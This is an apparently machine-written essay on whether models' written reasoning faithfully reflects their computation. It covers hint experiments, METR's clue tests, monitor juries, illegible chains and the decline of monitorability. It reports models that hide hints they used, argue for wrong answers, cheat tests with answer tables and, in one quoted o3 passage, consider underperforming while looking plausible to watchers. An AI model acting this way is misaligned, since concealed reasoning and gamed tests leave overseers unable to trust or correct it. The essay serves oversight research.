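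An overseer often needs to know the form of a model's reasoning. In their games, the state is something the speaker sees, such as a colour or a position on the road. If the state behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer is just the total of 36 and 59, its reply about carrying the 1 is an excellent rendering, because the reader ends up believing that the total is 95. If the state includes how the model reached the total, the same reply is a bad rendering. The formula doesn't determine which state to use. Someone has to specify what readers should have true beliefs about, and then find out what is true of it without relying on the rendering.

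### Could incompatible renderings all fit?

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that there is always a fact for translators to discover. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language without an interpreter or dictionary. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". *Does Meaning Evolve?* describes how the linguist guesses that this means "there is a rabbit" and checks the guess against later uses of the word.

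But whenever there is a rabbit, there are also connected rabbit parts and a brief stage in the life of a rabbit. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but they would first have to translate the local word for "same", and an unusual translation of that word can make up for an unusual translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that linguists could write translation manuals that contradict one another and yet all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. He did not think any one of them was the correct one. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

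*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who study a network's internal states to Quine's linguist. *Concept Alignment* (2024) applies Quine's argument to conversations between people and systems like ChatGPT, and argues that taking part in a conversation does not show that the two sides share the concepts behind the words.

Engineers can record every activation in a model and change any of them, which gives them a large advantage over the linguist, who can only observe and question the speakers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this access settles which account is right, using networks small enough to search for every explanation of certain kinds.

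One of their networks, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A person might work this out by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or they might check whether only the first is 1, and then whether only the second is. Both methods always give the same answer, but they are different ways of reasoning and would need different English explanations.

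The researchers applied two tests that people in the field use. In the first, they deleted parts of the network and found 85 remaining pieces, or circuits, that still gave all the right answers. In the second, they looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logical step consistent with its activations, and found about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 altogether.

In the other test, researchers start from a candidate algorithm and look for a group of neurons that can stand for its steps, so that changing the neurons' values alters the output as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Comparing the matches by simplicity did not identify a single best one either.

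These totals overstate the difficulty of producing an English rendering. Méloux and colleagues counted the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but an overseer might describe both in the same words. However, different algorithms also passed, and their descriptions would differ.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. But training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. This gives some reason to hope that a model with many abilities is harder to misdescribe, because an explanation has to fit more behaviour. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should show why.

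### The case for a correct answer

Activations are not messages to anyone, unlike what Quine's speakers said to each other or what the agents in the driving game sent each other. No author intended an activation to mean "near 92", so its translator cannot ask what the author meant, as a translator of Plato can, or be loyal to the author's intentions, as Nord requires.

One response is to treat the rest of the network as the listener, as Andreas and colleagues suggest for networks in which one part encodes an input and another produces the output. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017) takes a similar approach. It uses a network's own decoder to determine what an encoded description refers to across many versions of a task, and looks for human phrases that refer to the same things.

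Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a more general answer in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, has something definite to find, because a network that handles new cases well must have learned some of the structure in its training data. In their view, the internal steps that use this structure already explain the output, even if no one has described them. They call an ideal account of these steps the "ur-explanation".

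An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the model's activations at each layer, over a given range of inputs. For example, column addition is behaviourally faithful to any model that adds correctly, but it is not explanatorily faithful to Claude 3.5 Haiku, because nothing in the traced computation matches the carried 1.

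Their account of what makes an activation stand for something does not mention an author or an audience. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they set three conditions:

- The activation must carry information about the thing.
- The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task.
- It must be possible to mislead the model by putting in the activation from a different case.

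The condition about use rules out facts that a researcher can read from an activation but that play no part in the answer.

In a longer version of the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique and that researchers can have good reason to think they have found it. They adapt the argument about science that if electrons did not exist, it would be a miracle that theories about electrons predict so much. Likewise, if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and its parts behave as expected when researchers intervene, it would be a miracle for the explanation to be badly wrong.

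Méloux and colleagues' results pose a problem for this argument. In the XOR network, thousands of conflicting explanations passed strict tests, and at most a few of them could be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that they require a match at every layer, rather than a circuit or a handful of neurons that behaves correctly. Méloux and colleagues suggest that requiring an explanation to account for the whole state of the network might rule out some of these explanations. But nobody has yet shown that a stricter test would leave only one, even in a network this small. The definition of explanatory faithfulness is useful without that result, because it specifies what an explanation has to match, and it rules out column addition even if many other explanations pass.

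Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede much to Vermeer's side of the translators' argument. They hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts its readers already have and what they want to do with it. A reader who needs a safety guarantee requires more precision than one who wants to steer the model roughly, and how to measure precision is also a choice. So a single correct computation could have several good English renderings.

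An English sentence does not specify activations, so to apply their definition to prose, someone must first derive a prediction from the sentence to compare with the activations. One kind of verbalizer does this by having a second model rebuild the activations from the description.

A rendering might also fail because its readers lack the concepts it needs to convey. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish machine concepts that people could learn, with effort and a good explanation, from "alien concepts" that people could never grasp. They call the hope that few important concepts are alien "explanatory optimism", but do not argue that it is true. If it is false, some renderings will have to omit concepts or replace them with familiar ones, and readers will not be able to tell from fluent prose which renderings have done so.

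### Useful explanations that describe nothing

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg defended the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, taking both definitions from work published in 2017 and 2019. They traced the phrase "faithful interpretability" to 1985.

Their clearest example, which works much like the word "few", is an imagined system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's decision. It highlights random meaningful words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use this system will make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. The system would score highly in an experiment that measured only how well people did with the explanations.

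Jacovi and Goldberg also set out the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, without endorsing them. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Addition is a counterexample, since a schoolchild and Claude 3.5 Haiku can both get 95 for the same sum by different methods. Any test that compares only outputs still relies on this assumption.

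### From the computation to the verdict

Even a faithful rendering does not guarantee good oversight, because someone still has to read it and reach a judgment. In November 2026, Li and colleagues described a chain from the model's computation to its written reasoning, or trace, then to its answer, and finally to a monitor's verdict. They argue that each link needs its own evidence and support this with two studies.

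In the study of security flaws in code, simple classifiers could detect from the model's activations whether its reasoning had identified a vulnerability. Classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the activations could simply have reflected what the model had already written. The researchers therefore removed the relevant pattern from the activations, and the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the content in the trace also played a part in the computation.

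Across three models, the jury of AI models marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, even though it had the reference answers. It unanimously accepted one claim that certain characters hidden in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. Two human reviewers rejected the claim because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same character. An independent expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the jury's failure is stronger evidence of a problem with the jury than with the reasoning it was reading.

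The other study had the opposite result. The researchers added a false hint to factual questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. A monitor that also had the correct answers was right in all 22 test cases about whether the hint had changed the answer. But anyone could have worked this out from the final answers alone, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the trace is faithful.

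About 73% of the traces mentioned the professor or other authority. A mention shows that the hint got into the written reasoning, but not that it affected the answer in the way the text describes. Seven methods for locating the hint's effect inside the model all failed to isolate a compact mechanism. The effect may be spread across the network, or the methods may have been too weak to find one.

Li and colleagues want researchers to report which links they have tested and which they have assumed. In their study of hints, they list the link from the written reasoning to the answer as an assumption. They suggest testing it by editing the reasoning or cutting it short, then checking whether the answer changes.

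## Does a written chain of thought report the computation behind the answer?

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut off chains of thought that models had written, or added mistakes to them, and let the models finish from there. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on the text. Otherwise, it had probably reached the answer some other way.

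A written chain of thought can be part of the computation that produces an answer, or it can be a report of how the answer was reached, which may or may not be accurate. Someone who multiplies 347 by 86 on paper needs the written steps, because the later ones use numbers from the earlier ones. If the same person wrote a paragraph about how they know that Paris is the capital of France, it would only be a report, and losing it would not change their answer.

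Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied on their chains of thought less than smaller ones did. They suggested that a larger model can more often predict the answer without a chain, which would make any chain it writes a report rather than a step in reaching the answer. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more, so the effect of size is unsettled.

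In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist objected to testing faithfulness by planting mistakes in a model's chain of thought. If a machine took over a person's voice, made them announce that everyone in France speaks Italian, and gave back control just as they had to name the main language of Paris, a sensible person would say "French". The test would count that answer as unfaithful because it does not follow from the words before it. A model that ignores a planted mistake may be doing the same thing.

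So the test shows whether the text determines the answer, but not whether the model's unaltered text describes how it reached the answer. A model could settle on an answer and then write an accurate account of how it did so. Its answer could also depend on a hidden code in the text, while the text reads as an argument for something else.

### The hint experiment

Nobody can yet read off the whole computation behind an answer, so researchers plant one cause that they know about and look for it in the text. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The experiment has four steps:

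1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The hint is the only thing that changed, so it probably caused the switch. A chain of thought that does not mention the hint leaves out a cause of the answer.

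Chen and colleagues used six types of hint. Four were fairly innocent: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, a visual mark beside the right options in worked examples, and an earlier turn in which the model seemed to have already chosen the hinted option. The other two suggested misconduct: the code of a grading function that revealed the answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system.

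Averaged across hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than chains that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving hints out to save space.

The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often argued for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's illustration, a model is asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer. A hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

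Omitting the hint is a different fault from inventing an argument for fish. If a chain of thought only omits the hint, everything it says about the computation may still be true, and the reader is missing one fact. If the argument for fish played no part in the choice, the reader is misled about why the model chose fish. One text can have both faults, as Babette Deutsch's translation of *Onegin* did when it dropped the girl's white skin and added her permission. The hint experiment counts omissions but doesn't measure how much of the remaining text is false.

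Chen and colleagues also tried to improve disclosure by training Claude on hard maths and coding problems, where it would have to use its chain of thought more. The disclosure rate at first rose from its starting level by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%.

### Clues that take some working out

All of these hints were easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" can choose C without writing anything down. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might be unable to avoid revealing its reasoning on harder tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

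METR first dealt with a flaw in the earlier design. A model that gets a multiple-choice question wrong without a clue and right with one may simply have guessed again. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 questions twice without a clue, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Anthropic's later work corrects for random guessing, but METR points out that a model that has ruled out one or two options will guess right more often than the correction assumes. So METR used maths problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model had failed ten times out of ten. If the model then gave the right number, it had almost certainly used the clue.

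METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, two colleagues email about a brainteaser in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and 8 inches remain. One colleague mentions that the target answer is the solution plus 4, so the target is 15 (3 + 8 + 4). To test whether a clue needed written working, METR asked the model to solve it immediately and write nothing but the answer. METR called the clue trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and classed it as requiring a chain of thought if the model was right 1% of the time or less. The three types of hint that METR borrowed from Anthropic were trivial for every model it tested.

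METR also used a looser standard of faithfulness than Anthropic's, counting a chain of thought as faithful if it either mentions the clue or contains all the main steps. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. This chain meets METR's standard because it shows every step of the calculation, even though it fails Anthropic's by misstating where the numbers came from.

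METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that required written working and found three in which a model plausibly neither worked through the clue nor acknowledged it. Those three may be labelling errors. By the stricter standard, which requires acknowledgement, the models were still unreliable on hard clues, often working through one without acknowledging that it was a clue.

METR then tested whether a reader could tell when the model had used a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the maths problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the prompt containing the clue. This detector flagged 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the runs in which it had not. These figures include the easy clues. Even on clues that needed no working, which the models often failed to mention, the detector caught 99% of uses on average.

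When a problem is too hard for a model, its chain of thought can reveal that it doesn't fully explain the answer, even if it never mentions the clue the model used. If the model makes several failed attempts and then writes that divine inspiration has told it the answer is 23, the reader learns nothing about the clue but can see that some working is missing. This is an advantage over a fluent translation such as Deutsch's, which gives the reader no sign of a gap.

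The detector's task was easier than a real monitor's, though. The runs with clues used problems the model could not solve, and the runs without clues used problems it could, so the detector may have relied on that difference. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because they ignored many by default. And a specificity of 96.2% is low for detecting something rare. If a model misbehaved once in a thousand runs, such a detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case.

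METR concludes that complicated misbehaviour, such as planning sabotage, should be easy to detect in the chain because the model needs the chain to carry it out. It does not expect the same for simple behaviour, such as flattering the user or letting an applicant's race affect a CV's rating. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes the conclusion about complicated misbehaviour.

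### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiment confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, so a linear account in words must leave most of it out. They repeated the experiment on three small models with three types of hint. At least 80% of the chains did not mention the hint, as in earlier work.

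They also studied the failures by adjusting a model's parameters to make it forget individual written steps, then checking whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the chains they could examine contained a step that affected the answer. So a chain that leaves out the hint can still contain part of what produced the answer.

Their main evidence comes from sampling many chains for the same question. If a model omits the hint only because each account is selective, some of its other accounts should include it. They generated 128 chains per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint:

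faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over questions

Here *n* is the number of chains that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is how many of those mention the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chains leave out the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the figure for one model, Gemma, rose to nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the metadata or marked with black squares, drawing more chains hardly raised the figure for any model.

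The 0.9 is only weakly reassuring, because a low rate of mention per chain can produce it. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 chains would have about a 0.89 chance of including at least one mention (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Any rate above zero produces a curve that rises as more chains are sampled. The result shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but an overseer who reads one chain will usually not see a mention. The flat curves are stronger evidence, because they show that these models almost never mention some kinds of influence, however many chains are sampled.

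Nostalgebraist had made a related point about people. They are not aware of everything that influences their decisions, and writing it all down would take too long. Nobody expects a human explanation to include every influence, so it is strange to demand this of a model.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a complete account, but overseers only need to know about the influences that matter to their decision. The professor's opinion was enough to change the answer, and mentioning it would take very few words. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to reason in fewer tokens went on acknowledging influences such as a user's opinion at about the same rate, except under very heavy compression. This result and Anthropic's finding that the less open chains were longer make lack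 of space an unlikely reason for leaving out the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava separated a hint's direct influence on the answer from its influence through the written chain of thought. They found that chains which never mention the hint can still carry some of its influence, because the hint changes what the model writes and that text then changes the answer. In such a case the text helps produce the answer but leaves out why the argument went the way it did.

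### Predicting what the model will do next

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help predict its answers to similar questions. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts how the first model will answer a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The questions include whether a patient has heart disease and which group of people a self-driving car should spare.

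The score is the share of the predictor's mistakes that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about a third. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from every model they tested helped the predictor, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. They reached the same conclusion using chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

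Even a perfect explanation could not prevent every mistake in predicting a model's answers, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this limit for three models before any extra training. The chains gave gains of about 30% to 38%, roughly half of the estimated maximum of 64% to 73%.

However, when the change to the question led the model to change its answer, reading the chain made the predictor 2 to 3 percentage points worse. A perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10 points. Overseers care most about cases like these, where a model's behaviour changes.

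One of their models shows that a chain of thought can become unfaithful while its text hardly changes. The original model predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its chains named glucose as the deciding factor. For patients with borderline glucose, it almost always answered "no". After training to shorten its reasoning, it answered "yes" for about half of these patients, but its chains still named borderline glucose as the main risk factor. The gain from reading the chains fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

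Prediction is also an indirect test of faithfulness. Someone who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 will correctly predict its answer to most additions, even if the model adds some other way. Mayne and colleagues' results show that explanations contain more information about what a model responds to than one would expect from the hint experiments, but they do not show that the model follows the steps it describes.

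### When the answer settles

If the written chain of thought is the computation that produces the answer, the answer should form gradually as the text proceeds. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested this step by step in nine openly available models. They used the logit lens, a technique introduced by nostalgebraist in 2020, which passes activations from the middle of the model through its final output stage to see which word they already make most likely.

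After each written step, the researchers recorded whether the model internally gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether that answer had appeared in the text. These two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the about 168,000 mismatches the researchers' detectors found, 58.0% were steps where the internal answer had stopped changing but the model was still writing what looked like deliberation.

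Li, Yang and colleagues call reasoning steps "confabulated" when they come too late to change the answer, though such steps could still be true. When the researchers replaced the text of some of these steps with text from elsewhere, the accuracy of the final answers stayed practically the same. At best, these steps describe how the model reached its answer.

How often a model's internal answer agreed with its text depended far more on the kind of task than on the choice of model. The two agreed on 91.4% of steps for one model on a set of explicit logic puzzles, but on only 4.4% for another model on a set of planning problems.

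These numbers have limitations. The researchers tracked only the correct answer, so a model that had settled on a wrong one would look undecided. They also counted the text as reaching the answer only when the answer appeared in it, so a careful person who suspected the answer early but checked it before writing it down would score badly. The test with replaced text supports the view that much of the late writing serves no purpose, but a check that finds no error also leaves the answer unchanged.

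The tasks on which writing a chain of thought improved accuracy most tended to be those where the text tracked the model's internal answer least closely. This complicates METR's picture, because it means a model can need its chain of thought and still write one that misleads readers about when it reached its answer.

### Making the answer depend on the text

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) treat all of these experiments as tests of whether information follows a single path, from the prompt to the chain of thought and then to the answer. In an unfaithful case, some of the information goes directly from the prompt to the answer. They set three requirements, where *P* is the prompt, *C* is the chain and *A* is the answer.

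| Requirement | Definition | A chain that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(A \| C) is low | Generalities that fit any of the options |
| Completeness | I(P; A \| C) ≈ 0 | An argument that omits the hint behind the answer |
| Necessity | Changing C changes A | An explanation of something the model already knew |

H(A | C), the entropy of the answer given the chain, measures how uncertain someone who has read only the chain is about the answer. It is 2 bits if four options remain equally likely, and zero if the chain makes the answer certain. I(P; A | C) measures how much more someone who already has the chain can learn about the answer from the prompt. It is above zero if swapping the professor's hint changes the answer while the chain stays the same.

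A chain can meet one requirement and fail another. Lanham and colleagues test necessity by cutting chains and planting mistakes in them, while the hint experiment tests for failures of completeness. Zaman and Srivastava could therefore find chains that omitted the hint but still affected the answer. Completeness alone is not enough either, because a model that answers "A" to every question satisfies it whatever its chain contains.

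Jia and colleagues also used the idea in two training methods. In the first, the model's answer cannot draw directly on the prompt while the parameters are being updated, so it has to rely on the chain. In the second, the model computes as usual, but training cannot strengthen the direct connection between prompt and answer. Neither method rewards the model for mentioning anything in particular.

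Experiments with these methods used small models and tasks that offered a shortcut. In one task, the model had to repair faulty code and could cheat by writing a table of the expected answers to the visible tests. With ordinary training, a model could do this while its chain of thought described a genuine search for the bug. The new methods made this cheating more visible in the chain of thought. In some settings, they also made models less likely to follow a wrong hint.

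*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a different method, which rewards a model for writing chains that are informative about its output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose chains other training had made less informative. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can influence whether a chain is the model's actual working or only a report of it. But neither method guarantees that a reader will understand the words carrying the information the way the model uses them, and some chains are already strange or dense.

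### Reasoning that models do not write down

METR's result depends on which tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that set of tasks is changing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

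One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the institute's tests, in which models had to solve maths problems without written working, which the headline compares to mental arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student several times as long as the hardest problems earlier models had solved. The institute also found that recent models are better at controlling what their chains of thought contain when instructed to.

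In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without a written chain of thought when they have become better at predicting text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Some changes to a model's design also improve this unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with pretraining. Developers want models that predict text well, so unwritten reasoning may increase as a side effect of ordinary progress.

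Wang and colleagues call the ability to reason without a written chain of thought an imperfect proxy for monitorability, because a model with that ability may still write its reasoning down. But some models appear to be writing down less of what a monitor needs. The Stack quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, in which the company acknowledges that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour. It adds that the chains are often shorter, and according to *Monitoring Monitorability*, longer chains are typically easier to monitor.

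Some developers might go further and adopt latent reasoning, in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state and produces no readable chain of thought. The experts the UK AI Security Institute interviewed for its May 2026 report disagreed about whether this will replace written reasoning.

### Which tasks need the text?

When a task needs more dependent steps than today's models can carry out internally, they do part of the computation in the written chain of thought. The most likely examples are long calculations, clues that have to be deciphered and plans with many stages. Nostalgebraist points out that models normally lose the benefits of a chain when they write a row of dots instead, so the words must contribute to the answer on these tasks. An overseer can learn a good deal from the chain about what the model did, although it may leave out what prompted the model to do it.

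A chain of thought is a report when the model could have answered immediately. This covers simple facts, easy sums such as 36 plus 59, and most decisions to follow a plain hint or agree with a user. The report can be accurate, but nothing about how the model works forces it to be. Many chains probably start as the working that produces the answer and become a report once the answer is settled.

An overseer can roughly test whether a model needed its chain of thought by asking it many times for the answer alone, as METR did with its clues. The chain was optional if the model usually gets the answer right without it, and probably necessary if the model almost never does. The result holds only for that model, since its successor may not need written working for a task that required it in 2025.

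Overseers can also make some tasks harder on purpose. A model may be able to lie without writing anything down first, so METR suggests questioning two copies of it separately. The copies would then have to coordinate on the same lie, which is harder to do without written reasoning.

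## Why does some model reasoning read strangely, and what does making it readable cost?

Making a task hard enough that a model has to write out its reasoning helps an overseer only if the overseer can read that reasoning. Most chains of thought are in fairly ordinary English, but some are not. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the blogger 1a3orn (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's o3 considers doing badly on purpose: "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." The sentence is clear enough, although "watchers" is an odd word for people who might check on the model. Another passage from o3 is much stranger: "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade."

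Other models mix languages, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did. It learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for results such as correct answers. Unlike R1, it did not first imitate written examples of reasoning. DeepSeek's later V3.2 model still occasionally puts 至少 ("at least") in the middle of English reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model available only to vetted partners, includes an extreme example from late in training, when the model was solving a card puzzle. It began in understandable language, but in most of its long attempts the reasoning gradually became incomprehensible. The published extract is mostly card symbols, arrows, hyphens and skull emojis, with a "verdammt" (German for "damn") and a long written-out scream. The model typically returned to normal writing shortly before using a tool or replying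 to a person.

Readers can decipher parts of the extract. In one place the model lists four cards, writes "FOUR" and adds four skulls. In another it mentions cells, lists three cards and writes "FULL". Someone who plays solitaire might guess that the puzzle has three spare spaces for cards and that the plan needs a fourth. No similar guess explains the sentence about marinade.

Schleiermacher warned that a translation can feel foreign because it keeps something of the original or because the translator was unskilled. Model reasoning may likewise read strangely because it keeps something of how the model reasons or because it is badly written. An overseer needs to know which before tidying it up.

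### Is reasoning getting harder to read?

Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and clipped phrasing. Passages that are almost completely illegible are rare. People who tried the model before release also complained that its writing was dense in places and that it explained what it was doing less often.

Later models have not consistently continued in that direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports scores for "un-human-like" thinking that is difficult to follow, averaged over about 4,100 test sessions. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did the scoring, so the scores could miss text that is easy for Mythos 5 to follow but hard for people.

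Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the newest models clearer than their predecessors. The testers were probably judging what the models write to users, so their view is little evidence of how clear the chains of thought are.

Apollo Research found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more frequent when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

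### A measurement and its problems

The best-known attempt to measure the problem is Jose (2025), *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which used GPT-4o to score how hard the reasoning of 14 models was to read. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases and random words in their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose in their final answers. Claude models were more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and, among models trained in the same way, in larger models.

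Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped models answer, by cutting off their reasoning at a threshold of legibility and making them answer from the readable part. Accuracy fell by 53%. The drop suggests that the illegible text helped, but the cutoff also removed any readable reasoning that would have followed. Jose acknowledged in a comment on 1a3orn's post that models might also do worse simply because they aren't used to working without the tokens they normally write.

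Nostalgebraist had used R1 a good deal, and Jose's examples did not look like its usual output. R1 is openly available, so many companies run copies of it, and some configure it badly. In nostalgebraist's experience, a badly configured copy sometimes produces "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words that can affect its answers as well as its reasoning, and Jose's examples looked like that. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist therefore reran the experiment with Jose's code, on the same 100 difficult science questions with three attempts at each, but used a different company's copy of R1.

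| | Jose's provider (Targon) | Second provider (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The second copy was easier to read and also better at the task. On the questions where the first copy had been hardest to read, it got 78% wrong and the second copy got 48% wrong. The first copy's gibberish therefore looks like a symptom of a fault in that copy, and R1 did not need it to do well.

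Jose found this "pretty convincing" and accepted that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. Its author found that different grading models gave inconsistent scores, and that Chinese words might raise a score even when they made sense in context.

The rerun doesn't settle whether illegible reasoning helps a model. Jose pointed out that it could help and still be worse than legible reasoning. Nostalgebraist agreed that the experiment had compared illegible reasoning only with legible reasoning, not with no reasoning at all. Jose had also sampled 100 reasoning chains for each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although legible chains did better on some questions and worse on others.

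The 53% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much models in general depend on unreadable text. Severe illegibility may also be less common than the R1 results suggested. Emmons and colleagues used a different scoring prompt and found that several leading models' chains of thought were easy to follow and contained most of the necessary reasoning, even on hard problems.

### Six explanations

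When training rewards only a correct answer, the reasoning doesn't have to stay readable, so it can become strange, but this doesn't explain why it does. 1a3orn sets out six possible explanations and suggests how to tell them apart. More than one could be true of the same model.

| Explanation | What the strange text does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Helps the model think | Removing it hurts accuracy a great deal |
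| A useless habit | Nothing, but it once accompanied good reasoning | Removing it hurts little or not at all |
| A fresh start | Gets the model out of a rut | It comes in long stretches, and removing it hurts somewhat |
| Concealment | Hides the reasoning from people | It is more common when people are likely to check |
| Random drift | Nothing in particular | Penalising it costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting routines | Nothing, because two learned habits are interfering | It appears on unusual questions, such as ones that combine separate topics |

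Useless habits can arise because reinforcement learning is bad at working out which words deserve credit. In one common method, a model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt gets a score:

score = its reward − the average reward of the group

Training subtracts the average score from each attempt's score and applies the result to every token in that attempt. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so the adjusted score is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If "marinade" appears once in every attempt, the effects cancel, because 2 × 0.75 equals 6 × 0.25. But if it happens to appear only in the two successes, training makes it more likely even though it contributed nothing. Most such accidents should average out over many problems, but a word that tends to follow good reasoning will keep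 getting credit for that reasoning.

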